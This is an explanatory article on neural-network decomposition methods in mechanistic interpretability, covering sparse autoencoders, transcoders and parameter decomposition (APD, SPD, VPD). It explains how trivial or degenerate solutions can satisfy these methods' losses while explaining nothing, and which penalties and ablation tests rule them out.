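# Telling genuine mechanisms from trivial or degenerate solutions when neural networks are decomposed

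## What decomposition methods do and how they can appear to succeed

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. It is needed because people choose how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Decomposition methods are one approach. They split a network's weights, or the internal activity those weights produce, into parts that researchers propose as its mechanisms. A mechanism here is a part of the computation that does one job and is used on only some inputs.

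Researchers find the split by optimisation. They define a loss, a number that falls as the parts get closer to having the desired properties, and a computer adjusts the parts until the loss stops falling. Some splits have a very low loss but explain nothing about the network.

### Weights, activations and superposition

A neural network passes a vector (a list of numbers) through a sequence of layers. The weights are numbers set by training and then fixed, arranged in matrices. The activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest common kind of layer, a weight matrix multiplies the incoming vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry of the result, and a second matrix multiplies the output of that function. One popular nonlinear function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The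 entries of the vector between the two matrices are called neurons. Transformers, the networks behind language models, alternate MLPs with attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Each of these layers adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

A neuron-by-neuron account of a network would be needlessly long, and many of the neurons would be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The account would still be perfectly accurate, as Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues grant in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025).

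The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. When several features are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with n, and a network can use these to represent the extra features. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, one active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference.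 If most features are absent most of the time, interference is rare, and a nonlinearity such as ReLU can filter out much of what remains.

In the best-known example from "Toy Models of Superposition", a small network has to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were often active, the trained network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Five features can't each have their own coordinate when there are only two, so anyone reading the coordinates one at a time would see mixtures of features.

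The difference between a feature and a mixture of features is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature without firmly committing to any, though they remarked that "cat" and "car" seem to be features while "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two. A decomposition method needs a measurable stand-in for that intuition and uses its loss as one.

### Two families of method

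Activation methods decompose the vectors that pass through a network. The most widely used is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An encoder first computes a strength for every dictionary entry, f = σ(Wx + b), where σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each entry, with its strength, is a latent. A decoder then adds up the directions in proportion to those strengths, and the result is the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises a loss with two terms, here in the form that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives:

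‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most of the m strengths to zero on any one input. Researchers care about L0, the average number of latents active on one input, but a raw count provides no useful gradient for training, so the penalty serves as a proxy. The coefficient λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that without the penalty, the autoencoder could memorise its training data.

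This formula describes only one layer's activations. It leaves out the weights that produced them and the later layers that use them, and *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) builds its whole argument on this omission. The formula also has no term for meaning. The loss would be just as low if all the dictionary directions were unreadable, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes. Researchers hope sparsity will produce readable latents, but they have to check whether it does.

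A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. It takes the *input* of an MLP and predicts that MLP's *output*, so that it can replace the layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained theirs on

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and the z's are the strengths of its latents. The attraction is that connections between layers become easy to read. The direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is the earlier latent's strength, which depends on the input, times a fixed number that anyone can compute from the weights. With a sparse autoencoder the original MLP still sits between the two latents, and its nonlinear neurons make the connection different on every input.

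A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends this to the whole network. Its latents read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), the predicted output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = W(1→ℓ)a(1) + W(2→ℓ)a(2) + … + W(ℓ→ℓ)a(ℓ)

where a(k) holds the strengths of the latents at layer k and W(k→ℓ) holds the directions they add at layer ℓ. The loss is again reconstruction error, now summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. Putting these predictions in place of all the MLPs gives a "replacement model", and researchers trace circuits in the replacement as a proxy for circuits in the original.

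Olah (2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*) thinks the field, himself included, underestimated how large a step it was to go from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder models what the activations contain, while a transcoder models a computation and can therefore produce the right output through a different mechanism from the network's.

Parameter methods avoid the substitution by decomposing the weights themselves. Lay all of a network's weights end to end and they form one long vector θ. Braun and colleagues proposed writing it as a sum of parameter components, each a vector of the same length:

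θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

with only a few of the P's needed on any one input. Their illustration is a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact might sit in many neurons across several layers, but they contend that a single vector in the space of weights implements it. On inputs that do not call for the fact, one could subtract that vector and the output would not change.

Storing many vectors, each with as many entries as the network has parameters, takes a lot of memory. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) therefore split each weight matrix into subcomponents of rank one. A rank-one matrix measures how far the input vector points along one direction and outputs a second direction in proportion. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for mechanisms in superposition, and subcomponents that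 work together can later be grouped into full parameter components. For each input, a small auxiliary network estimates the causal importance of each subcomponent as a number from 0 to 1. The higher the number, the less the subcomponent can be ablated (scaled down or removed) without changing the output. Training pushes these numbers towards zero while checking that the ablations they permit leave the output intact. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues later used a successor method to decompose a small but complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

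### Criteria of success

Across both families, researchers judge a decomposition by some selection of five properties.

| Criterion | What it requires | A usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural match | The decomposed model gives the same outputs as the original, whatever the route | Rise in prediction error when the decomposition replaces the original |
| Parameter faithfulness | The components sum to the original weights | Squared difference between the sum and the weights |
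| Mechanistic faithfulness | The parts compute the output by the same steps as the original | Whether both models respond alike to perturbations, or whether the output survives ablation of parts that should not matter |
| Minimality | As few parts as possible are needed on any one input | L0 |
| Simplicity | Each part contains as little computational machinery as possible | Rank of the part's matrices |

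Researchers use "faithfulness" for each of the first three of these, so someone reading several papers can easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

The behavioural sense is the older one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used faithfulness as a criterion for a circuit of 26 attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a circuit as faithful when it performs about as well alone as the full model does. Dunefsky and colleagues stay close to this usage. They call a transcoder's reconstruction error its "faithfulness loss" and also measure faithfulness by how much the language model's predictions get worse once the transcoder is in place.

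Braun and colleagues mean something else, namely that the components add up to the original weights, and they take care to separate the two senses. Components that sum to the right weights must reproduce the network's behaviour when all of them are switched on. The reverse does not hold, since two networks with different weights can behave identically. (For a transcoder the question does not even arise, because it has weights of its own.)

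Mechanistic faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish, and neither of the others guarantees it. Any set of vectors can be made to sum to a network's weights by adding one more vector that makes up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues correct their replacement model so that, on a given prompt, every activation and output exactly matches the original, but they warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. They test for this by perturbing both models and comparing the responses. Bushnaq and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, apply the idea to components by requiring that every subset that includes all the causally important ones be enough to compute the output. Switching off all the unimportant components together is a weaker test, because two that cancel each other out would pass it.

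### One component equal to the model

A network can be trivially decomposed into a single parameter component equal to θ, the network's full set of weights. This decomposition reproduces every output with zero error and sums exactly to the original weights. It uses one component per input, the fewest possible for a working network. It is even mechanistically faithful, because it computes everything by the same steps as the original. But we learn nothing from it about how the network works. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, one of the inventors of the parameter approach, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that this case is why the method also needs a simplicity requirement.

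This solution is trivial because it meets some of the criteria without dividing anything. Degenerate solutions score well on the training loss without matching the network's mechanisms, and trivial solutions are the most obvious kind.

Simplicity does rule out the single component, though only if it carries enough weight in the loss. Braun and colleagues derive their loss from the principle that the best description is the shortest one. In its idealised form, the cost of describing what the network does on one input is

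(number of active components) × log₂(total components) + α × (total rank of the active components)

Suppose a network consists of one 100-by-100 matrix of full rank. Treated as a single component, it has a description length of 100α on every input, because log₂(1) is zero. Now suppose the matrix also splits into 100 rank-one pieces, of which a typical input needs five. The description length for that input is then 5 × log₂(100) + 5α, or about 33 + 5α, which is shorter only when α is above roughly 0.35. At α = 0, as Braun and colleagues note, all the components merge and the method returns the original network. As α grows without limit, everything splits into rank-one pieces. So α determines how finely the method divides the network, and a person has to set it.

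Olah ranks simplicity below mechanistic faithfulness, arguing that an account of a network is harder to understand if it lacks simplicity but may be false if it lacks faithfulness. That ranking seems right in most cases, but a decomposition into a single component doesn't help us understand the network at all.

Which requirements, beyond those the single component easily meets, rule out less obvious degenerate solutions? And if a decomposition meets them all, how would anyone know it is the real one?

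A low loss cannot show whether a decomposition has found genuine mechanisms, partly because the loss depends on how its criteria are weighted. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their criteria can conflict, so in practice researchers choose a weight for each and minimise the weighted total. The result is the best decomposition under those weights, and different weights can produce a different one.

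The loss also leaves out much of how an output is computed. Olah compares this to sorting a list, which many different algorithms can do with the same result. A transcoder could have low error on its training data and still use a mechanism the original does not, one that might behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs. Olah finds it partly reassuring that a transcoder has to match the original after every layer, since two sorting algorithms that agreed on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This is a reasonable point, but matching at every layer only reduces the room for divergence, and he goes on to construct a case in which a transcoder does diverge. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness.

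Sparse reconstruction is a proxy for finding the features that generated the data, and the loss alone does not show whether a method has found them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* cites both experiments and theory in which sparse reconstruction does recover those features. But in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), autoencoders recovered known features poorly, even from data that met their assumptions exactly. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs the ground truth, meaning the mechanisms or features known to be present because someone built, planted or proved them, and nobody has that for a language model.

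It is not settled whether there is a ground truth to find. Sharkey told Filan that he was undecided about whether a natural network has true parts or whether there are only better and worse descriptions of it, in which case the shortest and simplest would be preferable.

Researchers have therefore looked for evidence beyond the loss. They have constructed solutions that achieve a low loss without capturing genuine mechanisms, proved when a decomposition is unique, and tested methods on toy networks and synthetic data whose mechanisms or features are known. They have also compared the methods' results with those from random networks and random components, and checked decompositions of real language models indirectly, since the correct decomposition is unknown.

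## Solutions constructed to satisfy a loss and explain nothing

The losses of the parameter methods include several terms to rule out sets of parts that would otherwise score perfectly while explaining nothing. The simplest such set is a single component equal to the whole network. Others are harder to spot, and understanding what is wrong with them requires some detail about the losses.

### Three losses

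Braun and colleagues published the first of the parameter methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. It trains the components P₁ to Pₙ on a loss with three terms:

‖θ − (P₁ + … + Pₙ)‖² + β × D(f(x|θ), f(x|A)) + α × R

Here f(x|θ) is the network's output on input x when its weights are θ. A is the sum of the components that count as active on x, and D measures how far apart two outputs are. R is the total rank of the active components, where the rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. Rank is an integer and gives no useful gradient, so in practice the method replaces it with a sum over singular values (roughly, the sizes of a matrix's rank-one pieces), each raised to a power of at most 1.

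APD decides which components are active by using gradients to estimate how much the output would change without each one. It keeps the k components with the largest estimates and runs the network again with only those. Researchers have to choose k in advance, and a poor choice distorts the result. Braun and colleagues tried the method on a network with 100 features, each present on 1 per cent of inputs, for which the natural choice is an average of one active component per input. But some batches of inputs contained more active features than that average allowed for, and some components ended up performing the computations for two features. Raising the average to 1.28 reduced this problem but spread some features' computations over several components.

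In June 2025 Bushnaq and colleagues dropped both k and the gradient estimates. Their stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) has no rank term, because its subcomponents all have rank one. To test the causal importance g that the auxiliary network predicts for a subcomponent, it multiplies that subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays whole. If g is 0, the mask can land anywhere from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.95, it can fall no lower than 0.95. When the predictions are right, the masked network should give the original output for every possible choice of the r's. There are infinitely many choices, so SPD draws one random set at each training step and relies on covering the range over time.

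The SPD loss has four terms. One is the squared gap between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights. Two measure the output error under random masks, one with every layer masked at once and the other with one layer masked at a time. The last is the importance penalty, which sums gᵖ over all subcomponents for some positive power p. When every g is either 0 or 1, this penalty counts the important subcomponents.

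Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in April 2026, keeps the random masks and adds worst-case ones. An optimiser adjusts the r's to make the output error as large as possible, while training adjusts the subcomponents to make it small. VPD also has a frequency penalty. A subcomponent whose importances add up to s over a batch of inputs contributes s × log₂(1 + s) to this penalty, so the penalty per use rises the more often the subcomponent is used. The difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents is kept as a remainder. VPD treats this remainder as unimportant on every input, so the masks can keep or remove it, and a further loss term keeps it small.

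The table lists five ways to defeat some of these terms.

| Construction | What it satisfies | What excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| One component equal to the network | Sum to the weights, output match, one active component per input | Rank penalty in APD; the rank-one limit and importance penalty in SPD and VPD |
| Causal importance of 1 everywhere | Sum to the weights, output match under every mask | Importance penalty |
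| One made-up component per input, plus a remainder | Sum to the weights, output match when all unimportant parts are off, one important component per input | Output match under random and worst-case masks |
| Two parts that cancel, both marked unimportant | Sum to the weights, output match when both are off | Output match under random and worst-case masks |
| Independent circuits merged into one rank-one matrix | Sum to the weights, output match under every mask, importance penalty | Frequency penalty |

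### The whole network as one component

Splitting a 100-by-100 matrix into 100 rank-one pieces adds nothing to its total rank. Superposition is a harder case because the ranks of the parts sum to more than the rank of the whole, so it is not obvious that splitting is ever worthwhile.

The small network that passes five features through two dimensions arranges them as a pentagon. Its 2×5 weight matrix W has one column for each feature. The natural candidates for its mechanisms are five matrices, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Each has rank one, and they add up to W, which has rank two.

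If the weights are held fixed and each feature is present independently with probability p, the undivided matrix adds 2 to the loss whenever at least one feature is present, for an average of 2(1 − (1 − p)⁵). The five separate parts add 1 for each feature present, for an average of 5p.

| Probability that a feature is present | Average cost of the whole | Average cost of five parts |
|---|---|---|
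| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 1.34 | 1.00 |
| 0.36 | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| 0.50 | 1.94 | 2.50 |

Splitting has an advantage only when p is below about 0.36. This calculation is an illustration, not a published result, and a network trained on features more common than that would probably have arranged its weights differently. Braun and colleagues trained their network at p = 0.05, where splitting has a clear advantage.

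The threshold also depends on the loss. It rises to about 0.63 if the pentagon is perfectly regular and rank is replaced by the sum of singular values, which APD used for this network. Adding a term for the bits needed to specify which components are active lowers the threshold. Picking one of five components takes log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, whereas a single component takes none, so at p = 0.05 the split has the lower loss only if α, the weight on each unit of rank, is above about 2.9.

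SPD and VPD do not allow a single component of rank two, but they do allow two rank-one subcomponents that are both important whenever any feature is present. The importance penalty on that pair is again 2(1 − (1 − p)⁵), against 5p for the five separate columns. So the trivial solution is still possible as a pair of subcomponents, and its penalty is still larger because the features are sparse. If the features were present most of the time, the undivided matrix would have the smaller penalty. That may be the right result, because a mechanism is supposed to be used on only some inputs.

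### Marking every part as important

If the auxiliary network in SPD outputs a causal importance of 1 for every subcomponent on every input, every mask is 1, the method never ablates anything, and the output matches the original network's perfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this would be optimal for the reconstruction loss, though pathological. The subcomponents could be almost any set of rank-one matrices that add up to the weights.

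The importance penalty excludes this solution because it adds to the loss for every importance above zero. Any positive weight on the penalty would be enough if training were noiseless, numerical precision were unlimited and inactive mechanisms had no effect on the output. Real networks don't meet the last condition, so the size of the weight matters. In the toy networks of the 2025 paper, too low a weight left several subcomponents marked as important for a single feature. Too high a weight pushed the importance of necessary subcomponents below 1, which made the output worse.

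The penalty discourages splitting a necessary subcomponent in two. The output would still depend on both halves, so each would have an importance of about 1 and the penalty would double. Similar penalties on activations lack this property. If a sparse autoencoder were penalized on the sum of its latents' squared strengths, it could replace one latent of strength 1 with two identical latents of strength ½, and the penalty would fall from 1 to ½.

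### A lookup table and its remainder

The importance penalty rewards keeping as few parts as possible on each input, by whatever means. One way to check the result is to keep only the parts marked as important and compare the output with the original. Bushnaq and colleagues report this figure but leave it out of the training loss. They say that almost perfect scores are trivial to obtain by training on it, and would not mean that the decomposition had captured any more of the network's computation.

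A deliberately absurd decomposition shows what can go wrong. For each input x in the training data, it includes a made-up low-rank component θₓ that produces the correct output on x by itself. This component has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One last component equals the original weights minus all the made-up components, and it is marked as unimportant on every input.

A decomposition can satisfy the loss by acting as a lookup table of the training data. Its components sum exactly to the original weights. For any training input, only one component is important, it has low rank, and it gives exactly the right output with all the others removed. This decomposition can be built without looking inside the original network, and it would fail on any new input.

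Braun and colleagues had described a similar solution in 2025, with a separate made-up network for each task instead of each input. That version is more worrying in practice because it might need only a few hundred components, while a lookup table for a language model's training data would need an impossible number.

The trick is easiest to follow in a made-up network with a single weight, which multiplies its input by 2. Suppose each of three training inputs gets its own component, which has to equal 2. The components add up to 6, so the remainder must be −4 to bring the total back to 2. On the first input, the first component alone gives the right answer. If we also keep the second component, which is supposed to be irrelevant to this input, the network multiplies by 4. If we keep the first component and the remainder, it multiplies by −2.

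SPD and VPD exclude the lookup table because they require unimportant parts to be removable in any combination, even partially. In the example, random masks would typically leave the weight off by about 1.4, and the worst masks by 4. A genuine decomposition has one component equal to 2, which is important on all three inputs, so no mask can change it.

APD's protection is weaker. Braun and colleagues also state the requirement about every combination, but checking it directly took too much computation, so they relied on gradient estimates to pick out the active components. A large made-up component would often have a large estimated effect on inputs it had nothing to do with, so it would be hard to pass off as inactive. But the estimates can be far off. In one known case, an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, so a tiny change to the weights has almost no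 effect, while a large change might have a large effect.

The stronger requirement also matters because researchers usually explain a network on one input at a time and hope to combine the explanations later. Suppose the parts in a set S₁ account for the output on one input and those in S₂ account for it on another. If unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, keeping them is also harmless, so the union of S₁ and S₂ gives approximately the right output on both inputs. Researchers could then build up from single inputs to a narrow behaviour such as closing brackets, and then to larger portions of the network. In the lookup table, by contrast, the union of two explanations multiplies by 4 and is wrong on both inputs.

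### Two parts that cancel

The lookup table works by cancellation. On the first input, the components marked as unimportant are 2, 2 and −4, which sum to zero. If one component gives the right output alone, and all the components together also give the right output, the others must cancel out.

The smallest example of the same defect is a cancelling pair, where one part raises the output by 3 and the other lowers it by 3. Removing only one of them shifts the output by 3. Because the requirement covers every combination of removals, both parts must count as important, and the importance penalty applies to both.

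That is the right result whether or not the pair is genuine. If the network contains two computations that oppose each other, an account that leaves them out is not mechanistically faithful. If the pair is an artifact of training, which can always create such a pair by adding a vector to one component and subtracting it from another, training can lower the loss by removing the pair.

VPD needs worst-case masks because small faults average out under random ones, even though random masks test many combinations. If a decomposition contains 100 cancelling pairs, and each part of a pair moves the output by only 0.1, the typical error under random masks is about 0.4, which might be mistaken for ordinary imprecision. An adversary that removes every part pushing the output upwards and keeps every part pushing it downwards produces an error of 10. The difference between random and worst-case masks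 would disappear with infinitely many samples and a random-mask loss of exactly zero, but no real training run meets those conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues found that training on random masks alone left decompositions for which an adversary could find much more damaging ablations.

They make a related criticism of earlier methods that learn a mask to find a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour. Those methods ablate only what the learned mask removes, so they test a single combination. A subnetwork found this way is unlikely to keep producing the behaviour when the removed parts are partially restored, and there is little reason to assume that it matches the original mechanism.

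### Independent circuits in one matrix

SPD has no explicit simplicity term because its design wrongly assumes that a rank-one matrix is already as simple as a matrix can be. Unrelated computations can add up to a matrix that still has rank one.

Suppose eight circuits all write to the same neurons. Each is a rank-one matrix u vᵢᵀ, where vᵢ is the direction that the circuit reads from and u is the direction that it writes to. Their sum is

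u v₁ᵀ + u v₂ᵀ + … + u v₈ᵀ = u (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ

which also has rank one. Bushnaq and colleagues take their example from a theoretical construction known as ping pong superposition, which packs 64 such circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. Only one circuit is active at a time, and groups of eight share exactly the same source or target neurons. Eight merged matrices can therefore replace the 64 circuits. They sum to the correct weights and pass every ablation test, since on any given input the seven matrices whose circuits are all inactive really are removable.

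The importance penalty does not favor separating them. If each of the eight circuits in a group is active on 100 inputs, and no two are ever active together, the merged matrix is important on 800 inputs and adds 800 to the penalty. The eight separate circuits add 100 each, for the same total. If two circuits were ever active together, merging them would lower the penalty.

The frequency penalty breaks the tie in favor of the separate circuits. For the merged matrix, the penalty is log₂(801), or about 9.6, for each of its 800 uses, which totals roughly 7,700. For each separate circuit, it is log₂(101), or about 6.7, for each of its 100 uses, which totals roughly 5,300 across all eight. Merging eight equally common circuits adds about 3 to the penalty for every use, because log₂(8) is 3.

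Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this problem in practice. Some subcomponents in their decompositions seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed strongly along the direction the subcomponent reads from, and the other when they pointed strongly the opposite way.

The logarithm was chosen largely by trial and error, though a justification was also offered. Storing a part's weights with finite precision introduces a small rounding error, which does damage on every input that uses the part. If twice as many inputs use the part, the total damage doubles, so keeping it constant takes a fixed number of extra bits for each doubling. On this view, a frequently used part has a longer description even if its matrix is no larger.

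The frequency penalty favours the lookup table, so using it alone would be risky. In the network with a single weight, the genuine component is important on all three inputs and has a penalty of 3 × log₂(4) = 6. The three made-up components are each important once and have a total penalty of 3 × log₂(2) = 3. The penalty separates merged circuits, but it would also split a general mechanism into copies, each for a few inputs, if the ablation tests did not make the copies unusable. VPD's two main additions to SPD therefore depend on each other.

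The frequency penalty closes one gap in the rank constraint, but nobody has shown that no others remain, so other kinds of hidden complexity may still go unpenalized. Rank and frequency are both proxies for how complicated a part's computation is, and Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no general measure of that complexity.

### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring a decomposition to withstand every possible ablation of its unimportant parts would be too strict and would rule out some decompositions that are intuitively correct. The case for worst-case masks might otherwise suggest such a requirement.

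Their counterexample again comes from superposition. When a network holds more circuits than neurons, each inactive circuit still adds a little interference. These contributions are unrelated, so they mostly cancel. Suppose there are 10,000 inactive circuits and each randomly raises or lowers some internal quantity by 0.001. The total will typically be around 0.1. But if an adversary removes only the circuits that lower the quantity, about 5,000 that raise it remain, and the interference grows to about 5. If the network tolerates noise of 0.1 but not 5, its output changes, and the correct decomposition into circuits fails the test. It could pass only by marking many inactive circuits as important, and then it would no longer explain which parts the network uses on each input.

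This objection is serious because the arithmetic is the same as for the 100 cancelling pairs. Many small effects that cancel on average can result from a spurious decomposition or from normal superposition, and the size of the worst-case error does not distinguish the two.

When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the adversary use the same r's for every input in a batch, so it can't tune them to the interference on one input. Interference differs from input to input, and a combination of ablations that amplifies it on one will usually do little on another. The adversary can still expose a systematic defect with shared r's. In the single-weight lookup table, for example, keeping all three made-up components and removing the remainder makes the network multiply by 6 on every input.

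During training, the adversary instead keeps a stored set of r's between batches and improves them by a few steps on each batch. This takes less compute, but the adversary could get stuck on poor values of r, which would make the worst-case term meaningless. The evaluation therefore starts with fresh masks.

They defend the restriction by pointing to how people use decompositions. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would choose one set of parts to remove and then run the edited model on all sorts of inputs. That choice is very unlikely to match the random noise on any particular unrelated input, and even if it did, the model's behaviour would get worse only on that input. If the defect were systematic, the same edit could spoil the model's behaviour on many unrelated topics.

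Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. Their own decomposition of a language model holds up to some extent against 20 steps of adversarial optimisation but fails completely against 160. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations that people are likely to perform, on the inputs those people care about. This is reasonable advice for editing a model, but it is less satisfactory for telling genuine mechanisms from spurious ones, because the same decomposition could pass for one purpose and fail for another. They accept something close to this when they concede that inactive circuits are slightly involved in the output, and that a description without them is only mostly faithful.

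The test may also be too strict because VPD ablates subcomponents before grouping them into larger components. If a mechanism has rank two, its two pieces have to be removable separately on inputs that do not use the mechanism, even though nobody would want to remove one without the other. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes much trouble in practice.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), who are outside the group that developed these methods, use no ablation terms in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They agree that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways, but they narrow the choice by tying each rank-one component to a feature in the network's activations. The components switched on must reproduce the weight matrix's output, and the same on-off pattern must also serve as a sparse code for the activations. When they added VPD's ablation and parameter-faithfulness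 losses, they found mixed or negative effects and left both out.

That is evidence that the ablation terms do some harm, at least in combination with another method, but it doesn't show that a decomposition can safely do without them. Cao and colleagues mainly judge their components by how interpretable, distinct and editable they are, and a made-up component could be all of those. Their loss doesn't require the components to sum to the original weights, or supposedly irrelevant ones to have no effect on the output. They train at most 36,864 components on two billion tokens of text, which is too few for a full lookup table but easily enough for a set of made-up components that each handle one kind of input.

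## Whether a correct decomposition exists and is unique

Penalties and ablation tests can rule out a bad decomposition, but they cannot guarantee that a good one exists. The papers that introduced the parameter methods leave this question open. Braun and colleagues want to split networks into mechanisms "if such mechanisms exist", and Bushnaq and colleagues note in a footnote that one would first have to accept that networks outside the toy setting have mechanisms at all. Both papers do assume that a network relies on different mechanisms for different inputs. If a network used every part equally on every input, no method could split it into parts with separate functions.

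The parameter methods also assume that each mechanism corresponds to a vector of weights that can do the mechanism's job alone, and that these vectors sum to the weights of the whole network. This additivity assumption is unusual, and it fails for a very small matrix.

### Additivity

Take a layer whose weight matrix is 5I, which multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5. Suppose the network represents three features in those two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart:

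v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.866), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.866)

The natural mechanisms are three rank-one matrices, 5vᵢvᵢᵀ. Each measures how far the input points along one feature's direction and writes the result back along the same direction, five times as large. The first matrix has a 5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The other two both have 1.25 and 3.75 on the diagonal, and their off-diagonal entries cancel. The sum is

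5v₁v₁ᵀ + 5v₂v₂ᵀ + 5v₃v₃ᵀ = 7.5I

which is half as large again as the original matrix. Shrinking each part by a third corrects the sum, but then the parts no longer do their jobs. On the input v₁, the first part alone gives 3.33v₁, and the missing 1.67v₁ has to come from the two parts that are supposed to be irrelevant.

No other three matrices would do better. The three directions sum to zero, so v₁ = −v₂ − v₃. Because the first part is linear, if it outputs zero on v₂ and v₃, it must also output zero on v₁. The pentagon network does not have this problem because its input has a separate coordinate for each feature, so each column of its matrix responds to only one feature, whereas in the 5I example the features already overlap when they reach the layer.

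APD would leave the matrix 5I in one piece, which seems right because the layer scales every input by the same factor. If the plane held a hundred million feature directions instead of three, splitting the matrix by feature would replace four numbers with a hundred million components. A criterion that always rejected a single component equal to the whole would therefore be wrong.

One could ask for something weaker than additivity. Suppose a network has three mechanisms, A, B and C. To switch them off separately, we need a setting of the weights for each combination: θ(ABC) for the full network, θ(AB) for the network without C, and so on down to θ(A), θ(B) and θ(C). If all of these exist, every ablation in the decomposition has a counterpart in the weights of the real network. That is a form of mechanistic faithfulness, and it does not require the further condition

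θ(ABC) = θ(AB) + θ(C) = θ(A) + θ(B) + θ(C)

The weaker requirement still rules out splitting 5I by feature, because no matrix can send v₁ to zero while multiplying v₂ and v₃ by 5. The requirement has to concern weights. If changing activations were enough, any decomposition would meet it, because one could compute what the ablated decomposition would output and overwrite the network's activations with that. But the weaker requirement gives up much of the compactness that additivity provides. With additivity, a hundred vectors determine the weights for all of the roughly 10³⁰ combinations of a hundred mechanisms, whereas without it, the weights for some combinations may not determine the weights for the rest.

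Whether real networks are additive, meaning that their weights are a sum of mechanisms, is an open question. One piece of evidence that supports the idea is that theorists have designed networks that compute in superposition by summing the weights of separate circuits, as in ping pong superposition. But nobody has shown that a trained network works this way. In the online discussion *attribution based parameter decomposition*, one of APD's developers said that observations from several research areas had informed the method, and a reader pointed to task arithmetic as further support. In task arithmetic, researchers subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and add the difference to another copy of the model to give it the same skill. This is encouraging because it shows that some *changes* to weights can be added together, but it does not follow that the original weights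 are a sum of mechanisms.

The main reason for doubt is the nonlinearity. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). When x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 1, it outputs 0.6. If we remove the weight on x₂, it outputs 0, because x₁ alone is below the threshold of 1. Each neuron in a real network has many inputs, so the weights would have to be rather unusual for each mechanism to work alone. In a preliminary look, Bushnaq and colleagues found that their subcomponents interact at neurons in simpler ways than the worst case. They speculate that this is due to the ablation requirement, since subcomponents that interact heavily are hard to remove separately. They do not regard this as definitive.

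If additivity failed, some components would count as important on inputs unrelated to their function, or ablations would damage the output when they should not. Checking that the components sum to the weights would not reveal the failure, because training forces them to do so.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even if a correct decomposition exists, others might satisfy the same criteria. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence and stated assumptions determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether explanations in mechanistic interpretability are identifiable, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

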